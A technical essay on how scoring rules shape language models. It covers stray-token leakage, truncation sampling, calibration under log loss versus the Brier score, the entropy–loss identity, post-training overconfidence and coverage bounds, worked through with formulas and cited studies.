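A model that leaks a little probability onto stray tokens can produce ruined text even when the leak hardly affects its loss. If the model leaks 1% at every step, the chance that a 500-token text contains no stray tokens is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7%. With a leak of 0.1%, the chance is 61%. To produce a clean text nine times in ten, the model can leak at most about 0.02% per token. That leak adds only 0.0002 nats per token to the loss, too little to notice in a typical loss of one or two nats.

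One stray token can also lead to more stray tokens. Hewitt and colleagues illustrate this with a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the previous four and is smoothed by mixing in a uniform distribution. Once the model generates a word that never followed the previous four in training, it has no counts for the new context and relies on the uniform distribution, so the rest of the text soon turns to nonsense.

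Larger models don't necessarily solve this problem. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, analyse a simplified model that derails whenever it generates a token it saw only once in training. They assume that the i-th most common token has a probability proportional to 1/i^α. After training on m tokens, the chance of derailing at each step is then proportional to

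m^(1/α − 1)

For ordinary text, α is close to 1, so the exponent is close to zero. More data hardly lowers the chance, because a larger corpus also contains more tokens that occur only once. For code, α is about 1.5, and the chance falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of the amount of data.

Cao and colleagues then had base models from four families, the largest with about 70 billion parameters, continue Wikipedia articles, stories and programs. As the texts grew longer, the models became less certain of each next token, although their loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly. A tenfold increase in model size reduced the gap between this uncertainty and the loss by only about 11% for prose, but by about half for code. The theory predicts a difference in this direction, but with only three datasets, the support for it is limited.

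### Cutting off the tail

The usual remedy is to remove unlikely tokens during generation and leave training unchanged. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both methods then rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. In the tea example, top-p with p = 0.9 keeps *tea* and *coffee* but removes *water*, even though *water* is a good continuation. In a starker example from Hewitt and colleagues, GPT-2 gives *Trump* a probability of 0.96 after *Donald*, so top-p with p = 0.95 removes every other surname. They prefer a minimum probability, which keeps several surnames here.

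In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) measured how often truncation methods exclude words that people chose. Across five open models and passages from books, news and Wikipedia, keeping the top ten tokens excluded 18% of the human choices. Keeping the top 50, or using top-p at 0.9, excluded about 8%. Each exclusion gives zero probability to something a person wrote, so the truncated model has an infinite log loss on that text. Cao and colleagues prove that a model could in principle stay stable without increasing its log loss, by adjusting each token's probability for how uncertain the text after it is likely to be, but their procedure is impractical.

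The importance of truncation depends on the temperature. Suppose a model gives *tea* a probability of 0.99 and each of 100,000 stray tokens one in ten million, so the stray tokens together have 1%. The table shows how that total changes with the temperature.

| Temperature | Total probability of stray tokens |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.001% |
| 1 | 1% |
| 1.3 | 29% |
| 2 | 97% |

In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that top-p at 0.9 kept a median of two tokens at temperature 1 and about 90,000 at temperature 2. At the higher temperature, a coding agent built on Qwen3.5-9B solved none of 100 software problems with top-p and 51 with top-nσ. Top-nσ keeps tokens whose logits are within a set number of standard deviations of the highest, so it selects the same tokens at every temperature. Choosing the tokens before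 applying the temperature also prevented the collapse for several other methods, which shows that the low-probability tail was the cause.

At ordinary temperatures, truncation may do little. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, notes that most default temperatures are between 0.6 and 1.0. Of 13 open models, six lost between 17 and 38 points on a test of knowledge and reasoning when the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, and truncation recovered most of the loss. La Rosa also compared samplers on six of the models that kept their accuracy and found no improvement from truncation at 0.7 or 1.0, though a gain of up to nine points is still consistent with the data.

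Roush and colleagues tested agents at temperature 1, allowing up to 500 steps per problem. The agents solved 46% of the problems both with top-p and with no truncation. One malformed command can end an attempt, so a 1% chance of a damaging token at each step would have stopped nearly all attempts. The models must produce such tokens much less often than that or recover from most of them. All the models had been through post-training, unlike the base models that Cao and colleagues studied.

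### How accurate the tail is

Tail probabilities are hard to measure directly. *Full-ECE* (2024) points out that many tokens in a large vocabulary are too rare for reliable calibration figures. A researcher would need about ten million positions where a token is given a one-in-a-million probability to see it occur ten times.

The total probability in the tail is easier to check, and it seems about right. In the comparison by Garcés Arias and colleagues, keeping the top 50 tokens excluded 8% of the models' probability and 8.1% of human choices. Top-p at 0.95 excluded 4% of the probability and 4.7% of human choices. People chose tail tokens slightly more often than the models predicted, whereas they would have chosen them less often if the models put far too much probability on the tail.

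A model can assign the correct total probability to the tail and still make errors within it. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, tested for such errors using an artificial language with known probabilities. They trained a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences from the web, treated its output as the language, and trained new models on a million sentences of that output. The new models underestimated the probability of unseen sentences from the language, especially rare ones, and overestimated the probability of ill-formed sentences. More training data reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

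Any imperfect model underestimates sentences from the true distribution on average, because the average log ratio of its probabilities to the true ones is minus the KL divergence. The more informative findings are that the error grew with rarity and that some of the missing probability went to ill-formed text. The models were small, and today's are likely to be more accurate.

### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

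Errors this far into the tail matter because people query language models billions of times a day, as Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. At a billion queries a day, an output with a one-in-a-million chance appears about 1,000 times. If a model raised that chance to ten in a million, the output would appear about 10,000 times. The error would add only 0.0000067 to the expected log loss and 0.00000000016 to the expected Brier loss, so training with either rule would do little to correct it.

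Ordinary testing is likely to miss such outputs. Angell and colleagues instead sample from an altered copy of the model that produces them more often, then reweight the results by how likely the original model was to write each response. This technique, called importance sampling, matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a simpler problem whose answers they could check. They fed random strings of tokens to transformers with one, two or four layers and asked how often a particular token would be the model's top choice. They ran each model on about four billion inputs to find the true frequencies, and selected tokens with frequencies between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The methods for estimating these frequencies could use only about 65,000 runs.

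To grade the estimates, they needed a rule that was sensitive to such small numbers. If the true probability is 10⁻⁵ and the estimate is 10⁻⁹, the squared error is only 10⁻¹⁰. They used the Itakura–Saito loss, a proper rule that depends only on the ratio of the true probability q to the estimate p:

q/p − log(q/p) − 1

This gives a loss of 9,990 for that estimate. If the estimate and the true probability were swapped, the loss would be 8.2, so underestimates are penalized far more than overestimates. By this measure, importance sampling did better than extrapolating from the model's internal activity.

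Parulekar and Liu place such rules in a family with the weight t^(−α). Squared error has α = 0 and the Itakura–Saito loss has α = 2, while log loss behaves like α = 1 when probabilities are small. They show that a rule penalizes underestimating by a given factor more than overestimating by the same factor only if α is above 1.5. Log loss is below that threshold, and in the *cocoa* table it gives a penalty of 0.071 to a forecast ten times too high and 0.014 to one ten times too low. Importance sampling often produced estimates of exactly zero for the rarest tokens, so they add a tiny constant to t to keep the loss finite.

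They then compared estimation methods on Wu and Hilton's benchmark. With α = 1.5, a new method that approaches the rare event in stages had the lowest loss on two of the three models and roughly tied for lowest on the third. With α = 2, it had a higher loss than an older method that tends to overestimate. Although both rules are strictly proper, a safety auditor who most fears missing a dangerous output would choose a different method from one who also worries about false alarms.

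## Whether log loss makes models overconfident

Log loss penalizes an overconfident forecast more than an equally underconfident one, so it ought to discourage overconfidence. Suppose the next word is *tea* with probability 0.9 and *cocoa* with probability 0.1. The table shows the regret for two forecasts, each wrong by 0.09.

| Forecast for *tea* | Log loss | Brier score | Spherical score |
|---|---|---|---|
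| 0.99 | 0.144 | 0.0162 | 0.0046 |
| 0.81 | 0.031 | 0.0162 | 0.0065 |

Under log loss, the overconfident forecast has nearly five times the regret of the underconfident one, because it gives *cocoa* too little probability, while the underconfident one gives it too much. The Brier score penalizes the two errors equally, and the spherical score penalizes overconfidence slightly less than underconfidence.

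Many neural networks trained with log loss have been badly overconfident. The best-known cases are image classifiers from the 2010s, and the main cause seems to have been repeated training on the same examples.

### Many passes over the same images

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared a five-layer network with a modern 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes. The five-layer network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was much higher than its accuracy. This was surprising because a 2005 study had found neural networks well calibrated on yes-or-no tasks.

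A classifier of this kind is trained on each image hundreds of times, always with the same label, so the best forecast on the training set under any strictly proper rule gives that label a probability of 1. A large network can approach this optimum by memorizing the images. After it classifies every training image correctly, it can still lower its loss by becoming more confident. This confidence carries over to new images, which the network often misclassifies.

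Guo and colleagues saw this happen late in training, when the log loss on test images rose while the share of wrong answers fell from 29% to 27%. A developer who chose the model with the fewest errors would therefore have chosen one with worse probabilities.

Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, traced the rise to misclassified images. They trained a 50-layer network for 350 passes over CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten classes. After pass 150, the loss on correctly classified test images kept falling, but the loss on misclassified ones rose enough to raise the average, because the network was becoming more confident in its wrong answers. Mukhoti and colleagues attribute this to the growth of the network's weights. A softmax can output a probability of 1 only if the logits are infinitely far apart, so log loss always pushes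 the weights to grow.

The Brier score also has its optimum at a probability of 1 for a memorized image, but its push towards certainty fades sooner. With two classes, the gradient on the correct class's logit has these sizes, where p is the probability of that class:

log loss: 1 − p

Brier score: 4p(1 − p)²

When p, the probability the classifier gives the correct class, is 0.5, the gradient is 0.5 under both log loss and the Brier score. When p is 0.99, the gradient is 0.01 under log loss and 0.0004 under the Brier score, 25 times smaller. After the same number of passes, a classifier trained with the Brier score should therefore be less overconfident.

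### Classifiers trained with each rule

Mukhoti and colleagues compared the two rules by training with each on 11 combinations of dataset and network. They measured expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of forecasts with similar confidence. They also tried temperature scaling, which divides all of a trained network's logits by one number chosen on held-out examples. This changes the network's confidence but not its answers. The table shows the calibration error for six of the combinations, in percent.

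| Task and network | Calibration error, log loss | Calibration error, Brier | After scaling, log loss | After scaling, Brier | Wrong answers, log loss | Wrong answers, Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 17.52 | 6.52 | 3.42 | 3.64 | 23.30 | 23.39 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-121 | 20.98 | 5.17 | 4.27 | 2.29 | 24.52 | 23.75 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 4.35 | 1.82 | 1.35 | 1.08 | 4.95 | 5.00 |
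| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 15.32 | 4.44 | 5.48 | 4.13 | 49.81 | 53.20 |
| Newsgroup posts by topic | 17.92 | 13.58 | 2.39 | 3.22 | 26.68 | 27.06 |
| Film reviews by sentiment | 7.37 | 9.01 | 2.62 | 2.79 | 12.85 | 12.85 |

Before scaling, the Brier models were better calibrated in 10 of the 11 combinations, often by a wide margin. After scaling, the log-loss models were better calibrated in seven of the 11. They also gave fewer wrong answers in eight and tied in one. Log loss therefore harmed calibration mostly by making the overall scale of the logits wrong, which one number could correct.

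The Brier score helped much less on text than on images. It slightly worsened calibration on the film reviews. The Brier models needed temperatures of 2.3 and 2.5 on the two text tasks, so they were still strongly overconfident. Two small classification tasks are weak evidence about language models, but they give no reason to expect the large gains seen on images.

Most of the best-calibrated models in the experiment used focal loss, which is improper:

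L = −(1 − p)^γ log p

The extra factor in focal loss shrinks the gradient on examples the network already gets right. With γ = 3 and two possible outcomes, the forecast that minimises the expected loss for an event with a true probability of 0.9 is only about 0.65. This bias towards flat forecasts can offset the overconfidence that comes from repetition, but the right amount depends on the task. On the film reviews, the model trained with γ = 3 had a calibration error of 16.05% and a best temperature of 0.5, so it was underconfident.

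Later tests of new losses for classifiers, including *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (2022) and *Dual Focal Loss for Calibration* (2023), still used the Brier score as a baseline. For its log-loss baseline, *Dual Focal Loss for Calibration* uses whichever of three strengths of weight decay gave the best calibration. Weight decay is a standard technique that keeps a network's weights small. Choosing the strength by calibration makes the comparison fairer to log loss, because Guo and colleagues had found that stronger weight decay improves calibration well past the point where it stops improving accuracy.

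Language models have mostly avoided this problem in pretraining. Many are trained on each document only once, so they have less opportunity to assign memorized text probabilities near 1. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) add that developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises, while developers of classifiers often watch only the error rate.

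### Why a language model's entropy equals its loss

Zucchet and Linderman proved that once training with log loss has converged, a language model's average entropy equals its average log loss on the training data. The entropy of a forecast is the log loss expected if the forecast is correct. A model whose loss is well above its entropy is overconfident, because real text is less predictable than the model's probabilities imply.

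The proof considers one small change to the model. The last layer of a language model multiplies an internal vector by a matrix of weights to get the logits. Multiplying that matrix by 1 + ε multiplies every logit by 1 + ε, which has the same effect as changing the temperature. In a context with true probabilities q, the expected log loss becomes

L(ε) = −(1 + ε) Σⱼ qⱼzⱼ + log Σⱼ exp((1 + ε)zⱼ)

and its derivative at ε = 0 is

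Σⱼ pⱼzⱼ − Σⱼ qⱼzⱼ

If training has reached a point where no small change to the parameters lowers the average loss, this derivative must average to zero over all contexts. With a softmax, log pⱼ is zⱼ minus a term that is the same for every token. That term cancels when we subtract the entropy from the expected log loss:

−Σⱼ qⱼ log pⱼ + Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ = Σⱼ pⱼzⱼ − Σⱼ qⱼzⱼ

The right side is the derivative, so the average difference between log loss and entropy is zero.

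The average log loss is also the entropy of the true distribution plus the KL divergence. A converged model's forecasts therefore have higher entropy than the true distribution, on average by the KL divergence. This doesn't make them underconfident in the sense of calibration, because a model with little information can make spread-out forecasts that are still calibrated, with a loss as high as their entropy implies.

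Zucchet and Linderman checked the identity on two families of open models, averaging over about two million tokens for each model. It held closely for OLMo 2 models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, and for eight Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion. This match was not guaranteed, because developers usually stop pretraining before full convergence. Larger models had both lower loss and lower entropy.

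The identity applies only to the data a model was last trained on. After fine-tuning on example answers, the OLMo 2 models satisfied it on the fine-tuning data but no longer on the pretraining data. The identity is an average, so a model could still be overconfident in some contexts and underconfident in others. It also applies to real text, not to text the model generates. Cao and colleagues found that as base models continue their own writing, their entropy rises above their usual loss.

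The overconfident classifiers fit the same account. Their loss and entropy both approach zero on training images, but their loss is far above their entropy on new images. Choosing a temperature that minimizes log loss on held-out images sets the same derivative to zero on those images, so loss and entropy become equal again.

### The same step with the Brier score

When we scale the logits by 1 + ε, the probability of token j changes at the rate pⱼ(zⱼ − m), where m = Σₖ pₖzₖ is the average logit under the model's own forecast. The expected Brier loss is −2 Σⱼ qⱼpⱼ + Σⱼ pⱼ², so its derivative is

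2 Σⱼ pⱼ(pⱼ − qⱼ)(zⱼ − m)

At convergence this also averages to zero, but each error now has an extra factor of pⱼ, so the sum is no longer the difference between log loss and entropy. Errors on unlikely tokens have little effect on the sum, although they can add a great deal to the log loss.

The proof applies to the earlier crude model, whose probabilities had to fall by a constant factor from *tea* to *coffee* to *water*. This is because changing the temperature of such a forecast gives another forecast of the same kind.

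| | Entropy of the forecast | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Best forecast by log loss | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Best forecast by Brier score | 0.52 | 0.80 |

Here the Brier score produces the overconfident model, but it can also produce an underconfident one. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a developer can change only the temperature of the overconfident forecast of 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02. Log loss is lowest at a temperature of about 2.5, where entropy and log loss are both 0.911. The Brier score is lowest at about 2.7, where entropy is 0.933 and log loss is 0.912, so the forecast is slightly underconfident. Training a softmax model with the Brier score therefore gives no general guarantee against entropy that is too low or too high.

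The output function matters too. If a network outputs its forecast v directly, without a softmax, minimizing squared error over the scale of the outputs makes Σⱼ vⱼ² and Σⱼ qⱼvⱼ equal on average. The average squared error then equals the average of 1 − Σⱼ vⱼ², the squared error expected if the forecasts were correct. This is the squared-error version of the identity, and it no longer holds when the network uses a softmax.

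### Calibration as a lack of easy improvements

The entropy identity concerns only one adjustment, changing the temperature of all forecasts at once. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) considered every adjustment that depends only on the forecast, such as replacing each forecast of 70% with 60%. They proved that for yes-or-no events and any strictly proper loss, a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such adjustment would lower its expected loss.

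For example, suppose events that a model forecasts at 70% happen only 60% of the time. Replacing those forecasts with 60% lowers their average log loss by 0.023 and their average Brier loss by 0.020. If the events happen 70% of the time, 70% is already the best single number under any strictly proper rule. A model can be inaccurate and still have forecasts that this kind of replacement can't improve.

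Real networks are never perfectly calibrated, so Błasiok and colleagues also proved an approximate version. It limits the adjustments to smooth ones and measures miscalibration by smooth calibration error, which compares forecasts with outcomes without sorting them into bins. For the squared error of a yes-or-no forecast, the bounds are

(calibration error)² ≤ possible gain ≤ 2 × (calibration error)

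If no smooth adjustment could lower the loss by more than 0.0001, the calibration error is at most 0.01. Similar bounds hold for log loss, with adjustments to the logits instead of the probabilities, and for a wide class of other proper losses.

Training with a proper loss does not guarantee calibration if the model can't make these adjustments. Błasiok and colleagues give an example with logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no label from a number x. Half the examples have label 0, with x spread evenly between −3 and 1, and half have label 1, with x spread evenly between −1 and 3. When x is between −1 and 1, the true probability of label 1 is 0.5, but logistic regression can only fit a smooth rising curve. In that range, its forecasts are too low when x is below 0 and too high when x is above 0, even though the curve has the lowest log loss of any that logistic regression can fit.

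A deep network can usually make such adjustments by changing its later layers. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that training will therefore achieve most of the available gains, though they describe this as a plausible intuition and not a theorem. Their argument also explains the overconfidence of the older image classifiers, which had no easy gains left on the training images but many on new ones.

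None of this favors log loss over the Brier score, because a network that learns well enough to leave no easy way to reduce its loss should be calibrated under either rule.

### From tokens to meanings

People usually care whether a whole answer is right, not whether each token's probability is accurate. A model asked for the capital of France may write "Paris" or "It's Paris", so its confidence in Paris is the total probability of all the ways to write that answer.

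Nakkiran and colleagues estimated this confidence by sampling 50 answers to each question at temperature 1 and grouping those with the same meaning. If 35 of the 50 answers are Paris, the model's confidence in Paris is 70%. A model is calibrated here if its confidence in the most common answer matches how often that answer is right. The team ran more than 650 evaluations on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Two of the four datasets contained mathematics problems, and the other two contained factual questions.

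Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. More accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones, and even most of the smallest models were well calibrated. But base models were poorly calibrated when they reasoned step by step before answering math problems. They were underconfident, since the most common answer to a grade-school problem was almost always right even when many of the 50 attempts ended in other answers.

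Calibration over meanings is surprising because nothing in pretraining groups answers by meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues explain it by extending the argument about easy improvements. Suppose a model gives its leading answer a total probability of c. Multiply the probability of every text that expresses this answer by e^τ, then rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1. The log loss on the real answer changes by

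−τ · 1[the real answer is the leading one] + log(1 − c + c·e^τ)

At τ = 0, the derivative of the loss is c minus 1 if the leading answer is right, and c if it is wrong. Its average over questions with the same c is the model's confidence minus its accuracy. If the model is 70% confident but right only 60% of the time, a small negative τ lowers the average loss. The best τ lowers it by 0.023 nats per answer, the same as in the yes-or-no example.

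To make this adjustment, a model has to change its next-token probabilities from the first word of the answer, so it has to predict before it starts writing how likely its final answer is to be Paris. This prediction is easy for a short factual answer but hard for a mathematics problem that the model has not yet worked through, which would explain why step-by-step reasoning breaks the calibration.

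Nakkiran and colleagues tested this explanation by training small add-ons to five Qwen2.5 models to predict, from the question alone, what mix of answers each model would give. Calibration was worst where these predictions were poor, mainly in step-by-step reasoning. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, also had poor predictions and poor calibration when it answered in sentences.

### Where the argument needs log loss

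For any proper loss, a model is calibrated exactly when no easy change to its predictions would lower the loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove a general version of this for answers grouped by meaning, but it requires the loss to score the whole answer. Token-by-token training meets this requirement under log loss, because the token losses add up to the loss on the whole answer, but it does not under the Brier score.

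The step from whole answers to tokens also relies on log loss. Nakkiran and colleagues show that the adjustment amounts to multiplying each next-token probability by

1 + (e^τ − 1)g

and rescaling, where g is the chance that the answer will be the leading one if that token comes next. This works because the adjustment to the whole answer is also a multiplication, which is the natural form for log loss. Other losses call for adjustments of other forms, and nobody seems to have shown that a model could carry them out as easily one token at a time.

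Theory therefore gives more reason to expect calibrated answers from log loss than from the Brier score. This advantage disappears when the answer is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, because the token's score is then the answer's score. Even without a proof for longer answers, a model trained with the Brier score could be calibrated on them, because the true distribution is still the optimum and a model close enough to it would be calibrated by any measure. The argument for log loss also relies on the unproved assumption that pretraining leaves no easy gains.

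### What post-training changes

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 contains the best-known evidence that post-training damages calibration. It plots the model's confidence in each option of a multiple-choice exam against how often that option was right. Before post-training, the points lie almost exactly on the diagonal, with a calibration error of 0.007. After reinforcement learning, the error is 0.074.

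Nakkiran and colleagues found the same pattern in open models. Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. Exceptions included grade-school mathematics, where these models were underconfident when they reasoned step by step.

One comparison included the base model Mistral-7B, a version fine-tuned with log loss on example answers, and a version given the same fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model to raise the probability of responses that people prefer relative to ones they reject, and it is not a proper scoring rule for the text. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This is one family of models, but the result suggests that calibration suffered when developers stopped using a proper loss, rather than when pretraining ended.

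Simple arithmetic explains why reinforcement learning would have this effect. Suppose a model answers a question by sampling and gets a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. If the possible answers have probabilities qᵢ of being right and the model gives them with probabilities pᵢ, the expected reward is

Σᵢ qᵢpᵢ

This is also the expected score when a forecast is scored by the probability it gave to the outcome, so it rewards exaggeration in the same way. If the most likely answer is right 60% of the time, a model trained to the optimum would give that answer in all 50 samples, so its confidence would be 100% and its accuracy 60%. Developers often add a penalty for moving far from the starting model, which limits this sharpening but doesn't remove the incentive for it. They can also reward a model for stating its confidence accurately in words, but stated confidence is a different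 measure from the probabilities of the model's answers.

Distillation can make a model more certain without any reward. Zucchet and Linderman distilled three Qwen3 assistants into a base model with 0.6 billion parameters, using mathematics problems. For every teacher, forward KL, the regret of log loss, raised the student's entropy, and reverse KL lowered it. The choice between these objectives mattered two to three times as much as whether the student trained on its own solutions or the teacher's. They measured entropy and not calibration, so the experiment doesn't show whether the extra certainty from reverse KL is justified.

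There is little evidence that log loss makes base models overconfident. Training that rewards good answers without scoring probabilities better explains the overconfidence of assistants. Log loss is more likely to be the cause when developers fine-tune a large model for many passes over a small set of examples, as they did with the image classifiers. The Brier score might help there, since its push towards certainty fades sooner, but making fewer passes or choosing a temperature on held-out examples might also help.

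## Whether log loss makes models cover every kind of text

The entropy identity implies that a converged log-loss model makes forecasts more spread out than the true distribution. Researchers often describe log loss as mode-covering. A mode is a peak in a distribution, such as one kind of answer among several. A mode-covering objective makes a model give some probability to every kind of text in the data, even if the model also gives some to text the data never contain. Part of the usual argument for this description applies to every strictly proper rule. That matters because a model trained with another rule might lose the rarer kinds of text if only log loss were mode-covering.

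### Forward and reverse KL

The regret of log loss is the KL divergence from the true distribution q to the forecast p, which machine-learning researchers call forward KL. Reverse KL swaps the two distributions:

forward KL: Σᵢ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ)

reverse KL: Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

Forward KL averages over the true probabilities, and reverse KL averages over the model's. In the original tea example, the true probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose one forecast leaves out *water* and raises the probabilities of *tea* and *coffee* in proportion. Another gives 10% to *gravel*, which never comes next, and lowers the probabilities of the three real words in proportion.

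| Forecast | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Brier regret | Spherical regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out *water* | infinite | 0.105 | 0.016 | 0.007 |
| Gives 10% to *gravel* | 0.105 | infinite | 0.015 | 0.009 |

Researchers call forward KL mode-covering because it has no upper limit when a forecast omits outcomes that occur, and reverse KL mode-seeking because it has no upper limit when a forecast includes outcomes that never occur. The Brier and spherical scores penalize these two mistakes about equally.

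A softmax keeps every probability above zero whatever the training rule, so the rule can affect only how small the probabilities become. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) instead argues that log loss's infinite penalty for zero probability forces a model to keep some probability on everything in its training data, and that this is what lets the model write new but valid text.

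*CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, calculates the reverse KL exactly for a model that can imitate only one of several non-overlapping kinds of item in the data. If that kind makes up a share w of the data, the reverse KL is −log w. With shares of 70% and 30%, the values are 0.357 and 1.204, so the model imitates the more common kind, and the objective doesn't penalize it for leaving out the other. The forward KL is infinite for both choices.

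However, the labels only describe tendencies. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) fitted a single bell curve to a mixture of two by minimizing reverse KL, and the fitted curve could still stretch across both peaks.

### Averaging under every strictly proper rule

Models hedge under every strictly proper rule, so hedging doesn't show that log loss is mode-covering, although people sometimes cite it as evidence. Suppose a model reads "The capital is" and can't tell whether the document is about France or Japan, which are equally common. It gives *Paris* and *Tokyo* 0.5 each whether it was trained with log loss or another strictly proper rule.

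The reason is that the expected score, Σᵢ qᵢ S(p, i), is linear in the true probabilities, a property that *Proper local scoring rules* lists among the basic ones. If the model must give the same forecast p in two equally common contexts with true distributions q and r, its average score is

½ S(p, q) + ½ S(p, r) = S(p, ½q + ½r)

Because the score is strictly proper, the right side is largest when p = ½q + ½r. Under the spherical score, for example, a forecast that is certain of *Paris* earns 0.5 on average, while one that gives *Paris* and *Tokyo* equal probabilities earns 0.71. If only 10% of the documents were about Japan, the best forecast for *Tokyo* would be 0.1 under every strictly proper rule. A model whose only problem is that it can't tell contexts apart therefore still gives rare kinds of text their share of the probability.

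### Models with too limited a form

Scoring rules favor different forecasts when the model can't express the best one, as the crude tea model showed. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) makes the same point about statistical forecasting. In *Optimal probabilistic forecasts*, Martin, Loaiza-Maya and colleagues (2020) found that fitting a model to the same score used to evaluate it can help more as the model's form gets further from the truth.

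Here is a case in which the rules disagree about coverage. Suppose each document contains two words with both an American and a British spelling. In 70% of documents both spellings are American, in 30% both are British, and no document mixes them. The number of British spellings is then 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities (0.7, 0, 0.3). The model chooses each spelling independently, with the same probability s of choosing the British one, so its forecast must have the form

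((1 − s)², 2s(1 − s), s²)

Under log loss, the expected score is 1.4 log(1 − s) + 0.6 log s, which is highest at s = 0.3. Under the Brier score, setting the derivative of the squared distance to zero gives 6s³ − 9s² + 4s − 0.3 = 0, whose only real solution is about 0.093. For the spherical score, write t for s/(1 − s). The expected score is then

(0.7 + 0.3t²) / √(1 + 4t² + t⁴)

This falls steadily as t rises from zero, so the best choice is s = 0.

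| | Both American | Mixed | Both British |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.70 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Best by log loss | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| Best by Brier score | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Best by spherical score | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Under log loss, the best forecast still includes British documents, but at less than a third of their true share, and it puts 42% of the probability on mixed documents, which don't exist. The spherical score selects s = 0, which gives no probability to British or mixed documents. Reverse KL also selects s = 0, because every other forecast that includes American documents includes mixed ones too. A strictly proper rule can therefore be as mode-seeking as reverse KL when the model's form is limited enough.

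The spherical forecast is better for someone who wants a single valid document, but the log-loss forecast is better for someone who can draw many samples and discard the bad ones. About one in eleven of its samples is entirely British, while the spherical model would never produce such a document.

The rules disagree because each scores the whole document as one outcome. If they scored each spelling separately, s = 0.3 would be best under all three. This model can't use one spelling to predict the other, so its best prediction would be the average, as in the Paris and Tokyo example. Token-by-token training with the Brier score would therefore not make it drop the British documents. The rules can still disagree in token-by-token training when a model has other limits, like those of the crude tea model.

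### The coverage profile

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, replaced the loose idea of covering the data with a number. Take a random prompt x and a response y from the data, and compare the probability q(y|x) that the data source gives the response with the model's probability p(y|x). The coverage profile at level N is

Cov_N = Probability[ q(y|x)/p(y|x) ≥ N ]

This is the share of real responses to which the model gives a probability at least N times too low, so a lower value means better coverage. N is also the number of answers a user is willing to sample, since an answer whose probability is 100 times too low takes about 100 times as many attempts to find.

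Forward KL is the average of log(q/p) over real responses, and the coverage profile describes how often that logarithm is very large. A low average limits how often this can happen:

Cov_N ≤ KL / (log N − 1 + 1/N)

The proof uses the ratio r = q/p. The average of 1/r over real responses is at most 1, because it is a sum of the model's probabilities. The KL divergence is therefore at least the average of log r − 1 + 1/r. This expression is never negative and increases with r when r is above 1, so it is at least log N − 1 + 1/N for every response the model fails to cover. Dividing the KL divergence by this amount gives the bound.

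The bound is weak for long texts. If the KL divergence is 0.01 per token, the total for a 1,000-token response is 10. With N = 1,000, the bound is 1.69, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. N would have to be about 10⁴⁴ to bring the bound down to 10%.

Coverage can be good even when the KL divergence is infinite. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a yes-or-no event. Suppose the event has a true probability of 0.001 and the model learns from 500 examples. There is a 61% chance that the event never occurs among them. In that case, a forecast of zero has the best log loss on the examples, and the KL divergence is infinite. Yet the coverage profile is only 0.001 at every level, because the model fails only on the event itself. With 10,000 examples, the model's estimate would be more than a third of the true probability about 99% of the time, and everything would then be covered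 at N = 3. The Brier score would select the same observed frequencies, so the example doesn't favor log loss.

### Where the proof uses the logarithm

The main theorem does depend on log loss. It concerns the model with the highest total log score on n training examples, out of a class of models that includes the true distribution. Write M(ε) for the number of models needed to approximate every model in the class to within ε in log probability on every response. With probability at least 1 − δ, for N of at least 8, Cov_N is at most a constant times

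A/log N + B

A = the smallest value, over all ε, of log M(ε)/n + ε

B = [log M(c log N) + log(1/δ)]/n

where c is a small constant. Term A is the usual cost of learning fine detail, but here it shrinks as N grows. Term B allows a much coarser approximation, since it only has to register large failures. Neither term includes the length of the text directly. For a simple class of language models in which the KL divergence can grow in proportion to length, Chen and colleagues show that length enters the coverage bound only through a logarithm.

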